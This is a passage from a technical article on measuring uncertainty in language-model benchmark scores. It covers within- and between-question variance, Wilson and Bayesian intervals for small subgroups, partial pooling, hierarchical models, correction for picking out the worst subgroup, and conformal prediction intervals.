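Two tasks with the same average score can have different sources of noise. NIST separated the variance between questions from the variance within them by fitting a mixed model, a regression that treats each question's difficulty as a random draw. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: "Penguins in a Table," which consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies," which involves judging whether a logical argument is valid. Results on Penguins in a Table varied less between trials of the same question and more between questions than results on Formal Fallacies did. For a model that scores 83% on both tasks, a single run with the same number of questions would give the same margin of error. Further runs would narrow the margin for new questions more on Formal Fallacies, because more of its variance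 is within questions.

The split also depends on the temperature the evaluator chooses, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the noise came from the models' varying answers to the same question. At 0.2, most of it came from the choice of questions, but the total noise was about the same. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a score more repeatable without making it much better evidence about new questions.

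Reporting only the variation between runs can make a score look more precise than it is. Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, has fewer than 100 tasks, and its developers based their confidence intervals on run-to-run variation alone. Wang considers this method incorrect for measuring an underlying ability.

When two models answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, so much of the effect cancels in the difference. For two models that each get about half of HumanEval's 164 questions right, Wang estimates that an unpaired analysis needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance at the 5% level. A paired analysis, which compares the models question by question, lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repeated runs help so much here because much of the noise that remains after pairing comes from the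 models' own randomness.

### The label depends on the target

Adding subgroups extends the formula by one term. Suppose the evaluator samples G subgroups from a wider kind, with n items in each and K runs per item, and let σ²(subgroups) be the variance of the subgroups' true scores. The macro score then has

SE² = σ²(subgroups)/G + σ²(between)/(Gn) + σ²(within)/(GnK),

where σ²(between) now refers to items in the same subgroup. More runs reduce only the last term. More items per subgroup reduce the last two, and more subgroups reduce all three. If the claim concerns only the subgroups in the benchmark, the first term disappears.

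The same randomness can therefore be aleatoric for one target quantity and epistemic for another. Suppose a model gets an item right 70% of the time. No amount of testing can remove the uncertainty about whether its next answer will be right, but more runs can make the uncertainty about its success rate on that item arbitrarily small. Both uncertainties come from the model's random choice of words. Similarly, the choice of items creates uncertainty about generalized accuracy but not about benchmark accuracy.

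Whether variance is reducible also depends on what data someone can collect. Wang calls the variance from the choice of questions irreducible, which is reasonable for an evaluator who has a published benchmark and can only add runs. But the benchmark's developers could reduce the effect of this variance on the standard error by writing more questions.

Young (2026) proves this observation in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In Young's example, all the training data come from one place, where labels are fair coin flips. The task is to predict a label in a second place, where every label equals the same hidden 0 or 1. The entropy split counts the whole bit of uncertainty as epistemic, yet more data from the first place cannot reduce it, while a single observation from the second removes it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty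 and how data are collected. Some uncertainty can be reduced with more data of the same kind, some only with data from elsewhere, and some with neither.

Similarly, another 10,000 questions from group A of the invented benchmark would give almost no direct information about group D. Random draws in the benchmark's proportions would help, but slowly, because only one draw in 50 is a group D question. An evaluator would learn about group D faster by writing more questions for it.

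### A detective game with three sources of uncertainty

When a model is compared with people, the choice of people is another source of uncertainty. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) turned a detective board game into a benchmark of 37 questions about 11 cases. Five computer science undergraduates played every case, and GPT-5 played each one five times. An automated grader gave each answer 0 to 3 points. GPT-5 averaged 2.10, against 1.43 for the average player and 1.80 for the best. Fitting a normal curve to the players' scores put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance.

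Leelawat and Griffin checked how far to trust this percentile with a bootstrap, which recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data. They resampled the runs, the questions and the players separately, then all together. The table shows the 95% intervals for GPT-5 and for GPT-4.1, an older model without extended reasoning.

| Source of variation | GPT-5 (98th percentile) | GPT-4.1 (53rd percentile) |
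|---|---|---|
| Runs | 96 to 98 | 45 to 61 |
| Questions | 90 to 100 | 34 to 71 |
| Human players | 93 to 100 | 1 to 82 |
| All three | 86 to 100 | 0 to 91 |

Their more cautious statement for GPT-5 is "86th percentile or higher", which still supports the conclusion that GPT-5 did better than most people like the players. The interval for GPT-4.1 runs from the bottom to the 91st percentile, so it supports almost no conclusion about the model's rank. An evaluator who reported only the variation between runs would have put GPT-4.1 between the 45th and 61st percentiles, and more runs could not have corrected that mistake. Adding more players would be the most useful change for GPT-4.1.

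Even the combined intervals are probably too narrow. Several questions concern the same case, but the bootstrap Leelawat and Griffin describe resamples questions rather than cases, so it would miss any correlation within a case. GPT-5's percentile also depends on the shape of a curve fitted to five people, because no player scored as high as it did.

### The dispute over the two terms

Much of the criticism concerns whether mutual information measures ignorance. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, consider a learner who knows nothing about a probability p and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The entropy split classes 0.72 bits of this learner's uncertainty as aleatoric and only 0.28 as epistemic, though one might expect nearly all of it to be epistemic. A learner who knows that p is either 0 or 1 gets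 the maximum of 1 bit epistemic, despite knowing more. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses better than it measures ignorance.

The figures are less strange if the target is the next outcome. Learning p exactly would still leave an average of 0.72 bits of uncertainty about that outcome, a reduction of only 0.28 bits. When p must be 0 or 1, knowing p determines the outcome. The objection holds if the target is p itself, which is closer to what an evaluator wants to know.

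Switching to variance solves only part of the problem. Grünefeld and colleagues prefer the variance split and describe it as free of the violations that Wimmer and colleagues found. It fixes one of them. The entropy split assigns slightly more epistemic uncertainty to a learner who spreads belief evenly over 0.45 to 0.85 (0.043 bits) than to one who spreads it evenly over 0.3 to 0.7 (0.039 bits), although the ranges are equally wide. The variance is the same for both. But both splits assign less epistemic uncertainty to the learner who knows nothing than to the learner who knows that p is 0 or 1 (1/12 versus 1/4 under the variance split).

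In practice, an estimate of randomness can also include ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on growing shares of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell as the training data grew. They should not have fallen, because the test images did not become any clearer. With little training data, the estimates had included some of the classifiers' ignorance as well as the randomness in the images.

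*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a finite set of predictors cannot produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. For example, if five predictors are each completely certain of yes or no, the aleatoric part is zero. They can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the epistemic part must be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. With N predictors, the two parts constrain each other this way when the aleatoric part is at most 1/N bits. Christensen and colleagues prove the exact boundary for two classes and conjecture it for more.

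This matters most for confident models, whose forecasts fall mainly in the constrained region. As Christensen and colleagues moved to larger image classifiers, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%, but larger ensembles raised it. Part of the fall may therefore come from using few, very confident predictors rather than from greater knowledge. Young proves that training can push every predictor in an ensemble to the same answer, so that their disagreement vanishes while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same.

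Other critics think the two terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are too few. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Bickford Smith and colleagues count four quantities that researchers have called aleatoric and three called epistemic. If a model is wrong, for example, the entropy in the data may differ widely from the entropy left in the model's forecasts after unlimited training. Bickford Smith and colleagues also show that a rigorous split into reducible and irreducible parts requires a loss function, a learning method and a policy for collecting data. Since nobody has unlimited data, they recommend estimating how much a realistic amount of new data would reduce the uncertainty.

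Ambiguous questions show how easily the labels can change. Asked "Who won the race?", a language model may be uncertain only because it doesn't know which race the user means. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, therefore divide uncertainty into three parts:

- Specification uncertainty is the part that learning the user's meaning would remove.
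- Residual aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains once the meaning is clear.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the part due to the model's own shortcomings.

Earlier methods classified all uncertainty left after clarification as epistemic, although some of it would remain even with perfect knowledge. The extra category, specification uncertainty, also helped identify ambiguous questions. On AmbigQA, which contains both ambiguous and unambiguous questions, specification uncertainty from a small Gemma model was higher for the ambiguous question in about 66% of ambiguous-unambiguous pairs. The ordinary aleatoric measure was higher in 50% of pairs, no better than chance.

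An ambiguous item causes variation that adding runs or items doesn't properly address. If the model guesses between two readings, its results will vary from run to run. More runs would measure its success rate on the flawed item more precisely, but only rewriting the item would remove the ambiguity. Items whose results often change between runs are therefore worth checking for ambiguity.

The best defence of separating randomness from ignorance relies on repeated observation. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, give the example of a model that reports a 50% chance that a bone in an X-ray needs a cast. The scans with this forecast might all be ambiguous, or half might clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which. One doctor's label per scan can't distinguish these possibilities. If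 two doctors label each scan independently, they will disagree on about half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

Ahdritz and colleagues ask the model to forecast a mixture of probabilities, such as "half of these scans are at 0% and half at 100%". The model is higher-order calibrated if the true probabilities have that mixture among all the cases that receive the same forecast. Ahdritz and colleagues prove, without assumptions about how the data arose, that the model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then equals the true value averaged over those cases, though not necessarily the value for each case. With k labels per case, the approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, but two labels are enough for some measures closely related to variance. The method fails where a second label is impossible, as with a health outcome that happens only once per patient.

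### Reporting the sources by name

Evaluators of language models have an advantage over doctors because they can usually run the same question again. A second run serves as a second label, so the strongest objections don't apply to the variances within and between items. These variances describe observable results and require no ensemble or assumptions about a model's beliefs. They still depend on the temperature, the population of items and whatever else the evaluator varies between runs, such as the wording of the prompt.

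Naming these sources is usually clearer than calling them aleatoric or epistemic. For the invented benchmark, a useful report after two runs would read, "The model scored 83.6% on 1,000 questions, each run twice. The margin is 2.0 points for new questions in the same mix and 1.1 points for these questions. The result changed between runs on 12% of questions, and more runs alone could not reduce the 2.0-point margin below 1.7 points." Readers can then see what each margin covers and what would narrow it.

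Neither variance reveals a consistent mistake by the judge. If an item's answer key is wrong, a model that reliably gives the right answer fails that item in every run, so the item looks exactly like one the model can't solve.

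## Estimating scores for small subgroups

Group D of the invented benchmark has 8 correct answers out of 20. The ordinary formula gives this score a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20) ≈ 0.110, so the 95% margin is about 21 points. The table shows the formula's results for each subgroup alongside the Wilson interval, which works better with few items.

| Task subgroup | Correct | Score | Ordinary 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
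|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 540 of 600 | 90% | 88% to 92% | 87% to 92% |
| B | 240 of 300 | 80% | 75% to 85% | 75% to 84% |
| C | 48 of 80 | 60% | 49% to 71% | 49% to 70% |
| D | 8 of 20 | 40% | 19% to 61% | 22% to 61% |

The intervals in both columns assume that the items in a subgroup are independent, and they would need to be wider if the items were related. The two methods nearly agree here, even for group D, because its score is close to 50%. They differ far more when a small subgroup scores near 0% or 100%.

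### Why the ordinary interval fails on small counts

If the model had answered all 20 of group D's items correctly, p(1 − p) would be zero and the ordinary interval would have zero width. With 19 correct answers, the interval would run from 85% to 105%. On a 20-item test, any score with one to three mistakes gives an upper limit above 100%.

The standard error is calculated from the observed score, so a model that gets lucky on a small test receives both a high score and a narrow interval. A model with a true accuracy of 95% has a 36% chance of answering all of 20 items correctly, which produces an interval that has zero width and excludes the true accuracy. Across all possible scores, the interval contains the true accuracy about 64% of the time with 20 items, and still only about 88% of the time with 100.

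*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both failures in real results. On a 20-question test in which models spell out strings by calling one tool per letter, some ordinary intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%. Such small sets are common because expert questions are expensive. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, had about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

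Bowyer and colleagues used simulated tests to measure coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for 80,000 sets in all. The ordinary 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers, also fell short of 95%. If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, every resample also contains 20 correct answers, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

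### The Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli intervals

The Wilson interval replaces the standard error at the observed score with the standard error at each candidate value of p. Let p̂ be the observed score and z = 1.96. A value p belongs to the interval if the observed score would lie within z standard errors of it:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p)/n.

This is a quadratic inequality in p, and solving it gives the limits

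[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

For group D, the centre is 41.6% and the margin 19.7 points, so the interval runs from 22% to 61%. The centre is the score the model would have with z² ≈ 3.84 extra items, half of them correct. A score of 20 out of 20 gives an interval of 84% to 100%, which is much more sensible than 100% with a margin of zero.

The Beta-Bernoulli interval is Bayesian. With a flat prior, which treats every accuracy p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the posterior after s correct answers out of n is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. This is the Beta distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s). Its two parameters are the counts of correct and wrong answers, each increased by one because the flat prior is Beta(1, 1). Group D's posterior is Beta(9, 13), with a mean of 41% and a central 95% interval of 22% to 62%.

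In the simulations, both methods had coverage close to the stated level at every test size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. They consider a third method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, too wide for most purposes. For group D, it would run from 19% to 64%. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true accuracy, which is useful when a red team finds no failures.

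The simulation favours the Bayesian interval because the true accuracies came from the same flat distribution as its prior, which guarantees the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also drew true accuracies clustered around 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small tests, but this problem faded quickly as the tests grew. The Wilson interval is also imperfect at some accuracies. For the model with a true accuracy of 95%, its coverage with 20 items is about 92%.

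None of these methods makes group D's interval narrow. A margin of 10 points would take about 92 items, which is 72 more than the group has. An evaluator who can't write that many more questions has to use other information, most obviously the results from the other three subgroups.

### Borrowing information from the other subgroups

An evaluator could estimate group D's score from its 20 answers alone (40%) or assume that all subgroups are alike and use the pooled score (83.6%). The first estimate is noisy, and the second ignores large differences. Partial pooling gives an estimate between them. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on ending evaluations early, argues that such estimates are more stable than either extreme, particularly when the numbers of items are uneven. The numbers are uneven in that paper because testing stops sooner for some items than for others.

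The simplest version uses a prior. Suppose the evaluator's knowledge of the other subgroups is worth 10 items at 70%, or 7 correct answers and 3 wrong ones. Adding these to group D's results gives

(8 + 7) / (20 + 10) = 50%.

The estimate moves from 40% to 50%, and the 95% credible interval runs from 33% to 67%. That interval is about 35 points wide, compared with nearly 40 for the Wilson interval.

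The strength of the prior should depend on how much subgroups differ. Let y be a subgroup's observed score, with sampling variance V, and suppose the subgroups' true scores have mean μ and variance τ². A partially pooled estimate is a weighted average, ωy + (1 − ω)μ. Its expected squared error, averaged over subgroups, is

ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ².

The first term is noise from the subgroup's own items, and the second is the cost of pulling the estimate towards the mean. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

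ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

A subgroup with many items has a small V, so its estimate stays close to its own score. If subgroups differ little, τ² is small and every estimate is close to the mean. *PEBS* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate differences between individual human raters.

The four scores of the invented benchmark have a variance of 0.049. Sampling noise accounts for about 0.004 of this (the average V of the four subgroups), which leaves τ² ≈ 0.045, or a standard deviation between subgroups of about 21 points. Group D has V = 0.012, so the weight on its own score is 0.045/0.057 ≈ 0.79 and its estimate is about 46%. Group A's estimate moves by less than a tenth of a point. The other subgroups count as only about 5 items in group D's estimate, half as many as with the simple prior.

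However, four scores are too few to estimate τ well. They are compatible with a spread between observed scores as small as 13 points, which would make group D's estimate about 54%. A much larger spread would leave it close to 40%.

### Hierarchical and mixed models

A hierarchical model estimates the mean, the spread and the subgroup scores together. Most such models work with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because adding an effect to a percentage could push it above 100%. An accuracy of 90% has log-odds of 2.2, and 40% has log-odds of −0.4. For item i in subgroup g, a typical model is

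log-odds of a correct answer = μ + u(g) + v(i),

where u(g) is how much easier or harder the subgroup is than average and v(i) does the same for the item. Statisticians call this a generalized linear mixed model when u and v are random draws, usually from normal distributions centred on zero. Fitting it involves four steps:

1. For given values of μ and the two spreads, the software calculates how probable the observed answers are.
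2. It finds the values that make the answers most probable, or, in a Bayesian version, combines that probability with priors for μ and the spreads.
3. It estimates each u(g) from the subgroup's own answers and the fitted distribution, so that small subgroups move further towards the mean.
4. It converts the results back to percentages.

A Bayesian version includes the uncertainty about the spread between subgroups in each subgroup's interval, which matters a great deal with only four subgroups. Estimating the item term also requires repeated answers to each item, from several runs or several models.

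*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents UK AISI software for fitting such models. In its first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The hierarchical model estimated its accuracy at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The ordinary 95% formula gives nearly the same intervals, 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues report that conventional error bars were much narrower and warn of overconfidence, but they compared bars of one standard error with 95% intervals. Partial pooling can improve these estimates only a little because each subgroup has more than a thousand items.

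The hierarchical model's overall score differed from the pooled score because it was midway between the two subgroups' scores. An evaluator can get the same change by reporting the macro score.

HiBayES is meant to give stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, but its question-answering examples don't test this, since their smallest subgroup had 257 items. With so little data, its priors could strongly affect the estimates. The prior for the spread between domains puts only about a 5% probability on a standard deviation above 0.2 in log-odds, or roughly 3 percentage points near an accuracy of 80%. In the example, the two domains were 37 points apart, and thousands of answers overrode this prior. Twenty answers from group D could not override it as easily, so group D's estimate would move strongly towards those of the other groups.

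The mixed models NIST fitted narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy but left the scores much the same. NIST adds the condition that the model must be well specified. Evaluators can check some of a model's assumptions after fitting it. For instance, an item with an extreme estimated difficulty may have a flawed question or answer key.

The assumption that success rates cluster around a typical value often fails. Luettgau and colleagues tested several models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with 10 attempts per task. On most tasks, models succeeded either every time or never. A statistical model that gave each task its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, predicted the results better than a plain binomial model.

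Subgroup estimates are also more sensitive than averages to modeling choices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used partial pooling across laboratory tasks to estimate how much AI helped beginners. For the core sequence of tasks, it estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate by 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). Alternative models gave broadly similar pooled estimates but different results for individual tasks. A reader who cares about one subgroup should therefore ask to see its estimate under more than one model.

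### When pooling misleads

The formula for ω minimises the average error over many subgroups, but it can increase the error for an unusual one. Suppose group D's true accuracy is 40%. With the prior worth 10 items at 70%, the partially pooled estimate would average 50% over repeated tests. Its typical error would be 12.4 points, compared with 11.0 for the raw score. Partial pooling with this prior reduces the error only if group D's true accuracy is between about 45% and 87%.

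The credible interval can also miss the true accuracy too often. If the true accuracy were 30%, the credible interval with this prior would contain it in only about 77% of repeated tests, while the Wilson interval would contain it in about 98%. Partial pooling makes a model look better than it is on subgroups where it does unexpectedly badly, which are the subgroups safety testers most want to find.

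A strong prior can decide the result by itself. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compare two simulated models on three tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 items. Model B's true accuracy is higher on the first task, at 52.5% against 50% for model A, and equal on the others. A bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy included zero. A hierarchical model gave an interval that excluded zero, which Longjohn and colleagues present as an advantage. But the hierarchical model reached the right conclusion because its prior already put model B at 52.5% and model A at 50%. That prior carried as much weight as about 4,000 items per task, while the first task had only 200 real ones.

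The two methods give similar results when priors are weak and data is plentiful. Longjohn and colleagues also compared them on an image benchmark with 19 tasks, each with 711 to 73,728 test images, using simulated answers that matched published accuracies. The leading model averaged 68.0% under both methods, and the intervals differed by about 0.1 percentage points at each end.

Partial pooling works best when nobody has a reason, before seeing the results, to expect one subgroup to differ from the rest. If group D is a language with little training data, the average score for three well-resourced languages predicts its score poorly. The Fay–Herriot model, which survey statisticians developed for districts with few respondents, moves each estimate towards a regression prediction instead of a common mean. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026)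 applies this approach to AI systems. For group D, the prediction could depend on the amount of training data in the language, or on how much worse earlier models did on the same 20 items.

It also helps to pool only related subgroups. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shares information between programming languages, for example, but treats law and coding as independent. It also uses a set of priors instead of one and reports the range of results. If the prior for group D could be worth anywhere from 5 to 20 items at 70%, the group's estimate ranges from 46% to 55%. This range shows readers how much the estimate depends on the 20 answers and how much on the evaluator's assumptions.

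### The lowest score out of many

Reports often single out the subgroup with the lowest score, but that score is usually too low because picking the minimum favors subgroups where chance lowered the score. Imagine a benchmark with 57 subjects and 100 items in each, on which a model's true accuracy is exactly 80% in every subject. Each score would have a standard deviation of 4 points. The lowest of 57 such scores lies about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean on average, at about 71%. Its 95% Wilson interval, 61% to 79%, would exclude the true 80%, even though the model is no weaker in that subject than in any other.

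A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time, so about 3 of the 57 intervals would miss on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 95%. The interval for the lowest score is the most likely to miss. The usual remedy is to use simultaneous intervals, which have at least a 95% chance of all containing their true values. The Bonferroni method achieves this by giving each of G intervals an error rate of 5%/G. The chance that at least one misses can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 5%, even if the subgroup scores are correlated. For 57 subjects, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 3.33, and the interval for a score of 71% widens to 54% to 83%, which includes the true 80%.

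For the four subgroups of the invented benchmark, the multiplier is 2.50, and the simultaneous Wilson intervals are 87% to 93% for A, 74% to 85% for B, 46% to 72% for C and 18% to 66% for D. Group D is clearly weaker than A and B, even after allowing for the fact that it was singled out for having the lowest score, but it may not be weaker than C.

A hierarchical model instead deals with selection by pulling subgroup scores toward the overall mean. In the example with 57 equal subjects, the scores vary about as much as chance alone would produce, so the model would estimate τ² as close to zero and move the lowest score almost all the way back to 80%. Luettgau and colleagues state that a hierarchical model needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons, which is right if the true subgroup scores follow the assumed distribution. Simultaneous intervals are safer when one subgroup may be a real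 exception, because their guarantee doesn't depend on how the true scores are distributed.

Selection doesn't explain every low score. If Gemma 2 9B's MMLU subject scores differed only by chance, the lowest would be near 66%. It was actually 39%, so most of that weakness is real.

New data provide the most convincing check on the worst subgroup's score. Another 100 questions in the unlucky subject would give a score of about 80% on average, because nobody chose the subject for its result on those questions. With large subgroups, an evaluator can use half of the items to identify the lowest-scoring subgroup and the other half to estimate its score. Group D would have only ten items in each half, too few to be useful, so it needs new questions. If the evaluator had named group D as the main concern before running the test, the ordinary Wilson interval would be appropriate without adjustment.

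An honest report includes the number of subgroups compared and the raw result. For the invented benchmark, it could read: "Group D had the lowest score of the four subgroups, with 8 of 20 correct (40%). The 95% interval, adjusted for comparing four subgroups, is 18% to 66%. Partial pooling with the other subgroups gives an estimate of about 46%, which assumes that group D resembles them."

### Resampling subgroups

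The hierarchical bootstrap needs no priors and does not assume normal distributions. In its full form, the software draws subgroups at random with replacement, draws items with replacement within each chosen subgroup, and recalculates the average score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages forms the interval. This interval is for the average across the wider population of subgroups, so it cannot replace an interval for group D.

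Evaluators sometimes use the name for a partial version of the method. *MÖVE*, for example, resamples only within each dataset and then averages across datasets. Its intervals reflect how much scores would vary with new questions like those in the existing datasets, but not how much they would vary with other datasets. For topic extraction, *MÖVE* has only two datasets, too few to estimate that variation.

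Even the full form gives intervals that are too narrow when a benchmark has few subgroups. It can only draw subgroups already in the benchmark, so it never produces one harder than group D. Resampling the four scores of the invented benchmark gives an interval of 50% to 85% for the macro score, while the calculation with Student's t distribution gave 32% to beyond 100% for the same claim.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used real results to measure how far the coverage of 95% intervals falls short when problems come from few sources. GSM-Symbolic contains many variants of school mathematics problems, generated from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 50, 20 or 10 templates and resampled whole templates to build 95% intervals for the score on the full pool. Coverage, the share of intervals that contained that score, was 97%, 93% and 85% respectively.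 The decline was steeper on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. With 40 tasks from eight, four or two repositories, coverage was 91%, 82% and 53%. With a single repository it was zero, because every resample was identical.

When a test has too few subgroups to show how strongly scores within them are correlated, earlier results from other models can be used to estimate it. Qiu did this for scores within a repository, then multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. Ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench Verified were enough to bring coverage to 94% or 95%, even for tests that used only one repository. The same approach worked on GSM-Symbolic for single attempts, but for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, coverage was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10.

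The remedy also relies on the new model resembling the earlier ones. Across the middle 90% of submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the correlation within repositories ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. With 20 tasks from each repository, the interval would be 6% wider at the low end of that range and 55% wider at the high end.

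## Why prediction intervals can fail a subgroup while holding on average

Most of the intervals so far describe averages, such as a model's accuracy on a kind of question. Sometimes an evaluator instead needs a range for one new case, such as the rating a human would give the next answer. Conformal prediction builds these prediction intervals from the errors a predictor made on earlier cases. It doesn't require a prior, a bell-shaped distribution or a good predictor. The intervals contain the true value at a rate the evaluator chooses, often 90%. But that rate is an average over all cases, so coverage in a small group such as group D can be far lower.

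### From past errors to a new interval

The version most people use is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) set out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. It keeps the data that shape the predictor separate from the data that measure its errors. Suppose a language model judge scores answers from 0 to 100, and an evaluator wants to know what a human expert would have given them. The evaluator can afford expert scores for only 99 answers, which become the calibration set. The procedure has five steps:

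1. Fix the judge, its rubric and its settings without looking at the 99 answers.
2. For each of the 99, compute the error, which is the absolute difference between the judge's score and the expert's.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the error in position ⌈0.9 × (99 + 1)⌉ = 90, where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose it is 12 points. This is the threshold.
5. For every new answer, report the judge's score plus or minus 12.

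If the judge scores a new answer 70, the 90% prediction interval for the expert's score runs from 58 to 82. In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the kth smallest calibration error, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. If k is larger than n, no such error exists and the interval must include every possible score. For 90% intervals, this happens when there are fewer than nine calibration cases.

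### Why the average coverage is right

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a fixed bank of items, even though these are not independent.

The judge does not depend on any of the n + 1 cases, so the errors on them are exchangeable too. If no two errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, and the chance that it is among the k smallest is k/(n + 1).

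If the new error is among the k smallest of all n + 1, at most k − 1 calibration errors lie below it. It is then no larger than the threshold, and the interval contains the true value. Otherwise at least k calibration errors lie below the new one, so it exceeds the threshold and the interval misses. Hence

coverage = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 calibration answers, this is exactly 90%. Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1), and ties can only raise coverage. The proof does not assume that the judge is accurate. A poor judge's large errors raise the threshold and widen the intervals, but coverage stays at 90%.

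This is marginal coverage, and it averages over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. An evaluator has only one calibration set, which may happen to contain unusually small errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent cases without ties, the coverage that a given calibration set achieves on future cases follows a Beta distribution. When (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, its mean is 1 − α and its standard deviation is

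√( α(1 − α)/(n + 2) ).

For 90% intervals, that is about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration cases and about 1 point with 999. A small calibration set therefore makes coverage less predictable but does not lower it on average.

### What the interval predicts

The same procedure works for other outcomes once the evaluator defines how to measure error. For example, an evaluator might predict an item's graded score from the results of earlier models. If the item is marked only right or wrong, the interval becomes a set containing "right", "wrong" or both. For a multiple-choice question, the set contains every option to which the model assigns enough probability, and the error is one minus the probability of the correct option.

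The prediction can also be that an answer contains no false claims. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) splits long answers into claims, gives each claim an uncertainty score, and removes those with scores above a cut-off. For each calibration answer, the evaluator notes the lowest uncertainty among its false claims, because any cut-off below that value leaves only true ones. The evaluator then chooses a cut-off that would have removed every false claim from about 80% of the calibration answers. Coverage here is the share of answers whose remaining claims are all true, so 80% coverage is a stricter standard than 80% of claims being true.

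All of these statements are about one item or one answer. Predicting a model's score on a whole new task requires each calibration case to be a whole task, which a later section discusses.

### A small group can go entirely uncovered

Marginal coverage is a weighted average of the coverage in each group:

marginal coverage = sum over groups of (group's share of cases × coverage in the group).

Suppose new cases arrive in the proportions of the invented benchmark, so that 2% belong to group D. If the intervals miss every case in group D and cover 91.8% of the rest, the marginal coverage is

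0.98 × 91.8% + 0.02 × 0% ≈ 90%.

Out of 1,000 new cases, the intervals would miss about 80 outside group D and all 20 inside it, or 100 in total. If coverage were equal in every group, they would miss 98 outside and 2 inside, which is also 100. Someone who checks only the total can't distinguish the two situations.

If intervals cover 90% of cases overall, any group that makes up no more than 10% of cases can have zero coverage. For group C, with 8% of cases, this would require 97.8% coverage across the other groups. Larger groups must have some coverage. In group B, with 30% of cases, coverage can't fall below 67%, because even perfect coverage elsewhere contributes only 70 of the 90 percentage points.

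Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. Accurate ranges for older patients don't help a young patient, who wants conditional coverage, meaning ranges that are right for 95% of people of the same age and history.

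### How a single threshold fails a group

Zero coverage is an extreme case, but some variation in coverage between groups is normal because the threshold comes from errors pooled across all groups. If the judge makes larger errors in one group, the common threshold is too small for that group and slightly too large for the others.

The table shows three versions of the judge example. In all three, the difference between the judge's and the expert's scores in groups A, B and C is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Only the errors in group D change. The calculation assumes the calibration set is large enough that its size doesn't affect the results.

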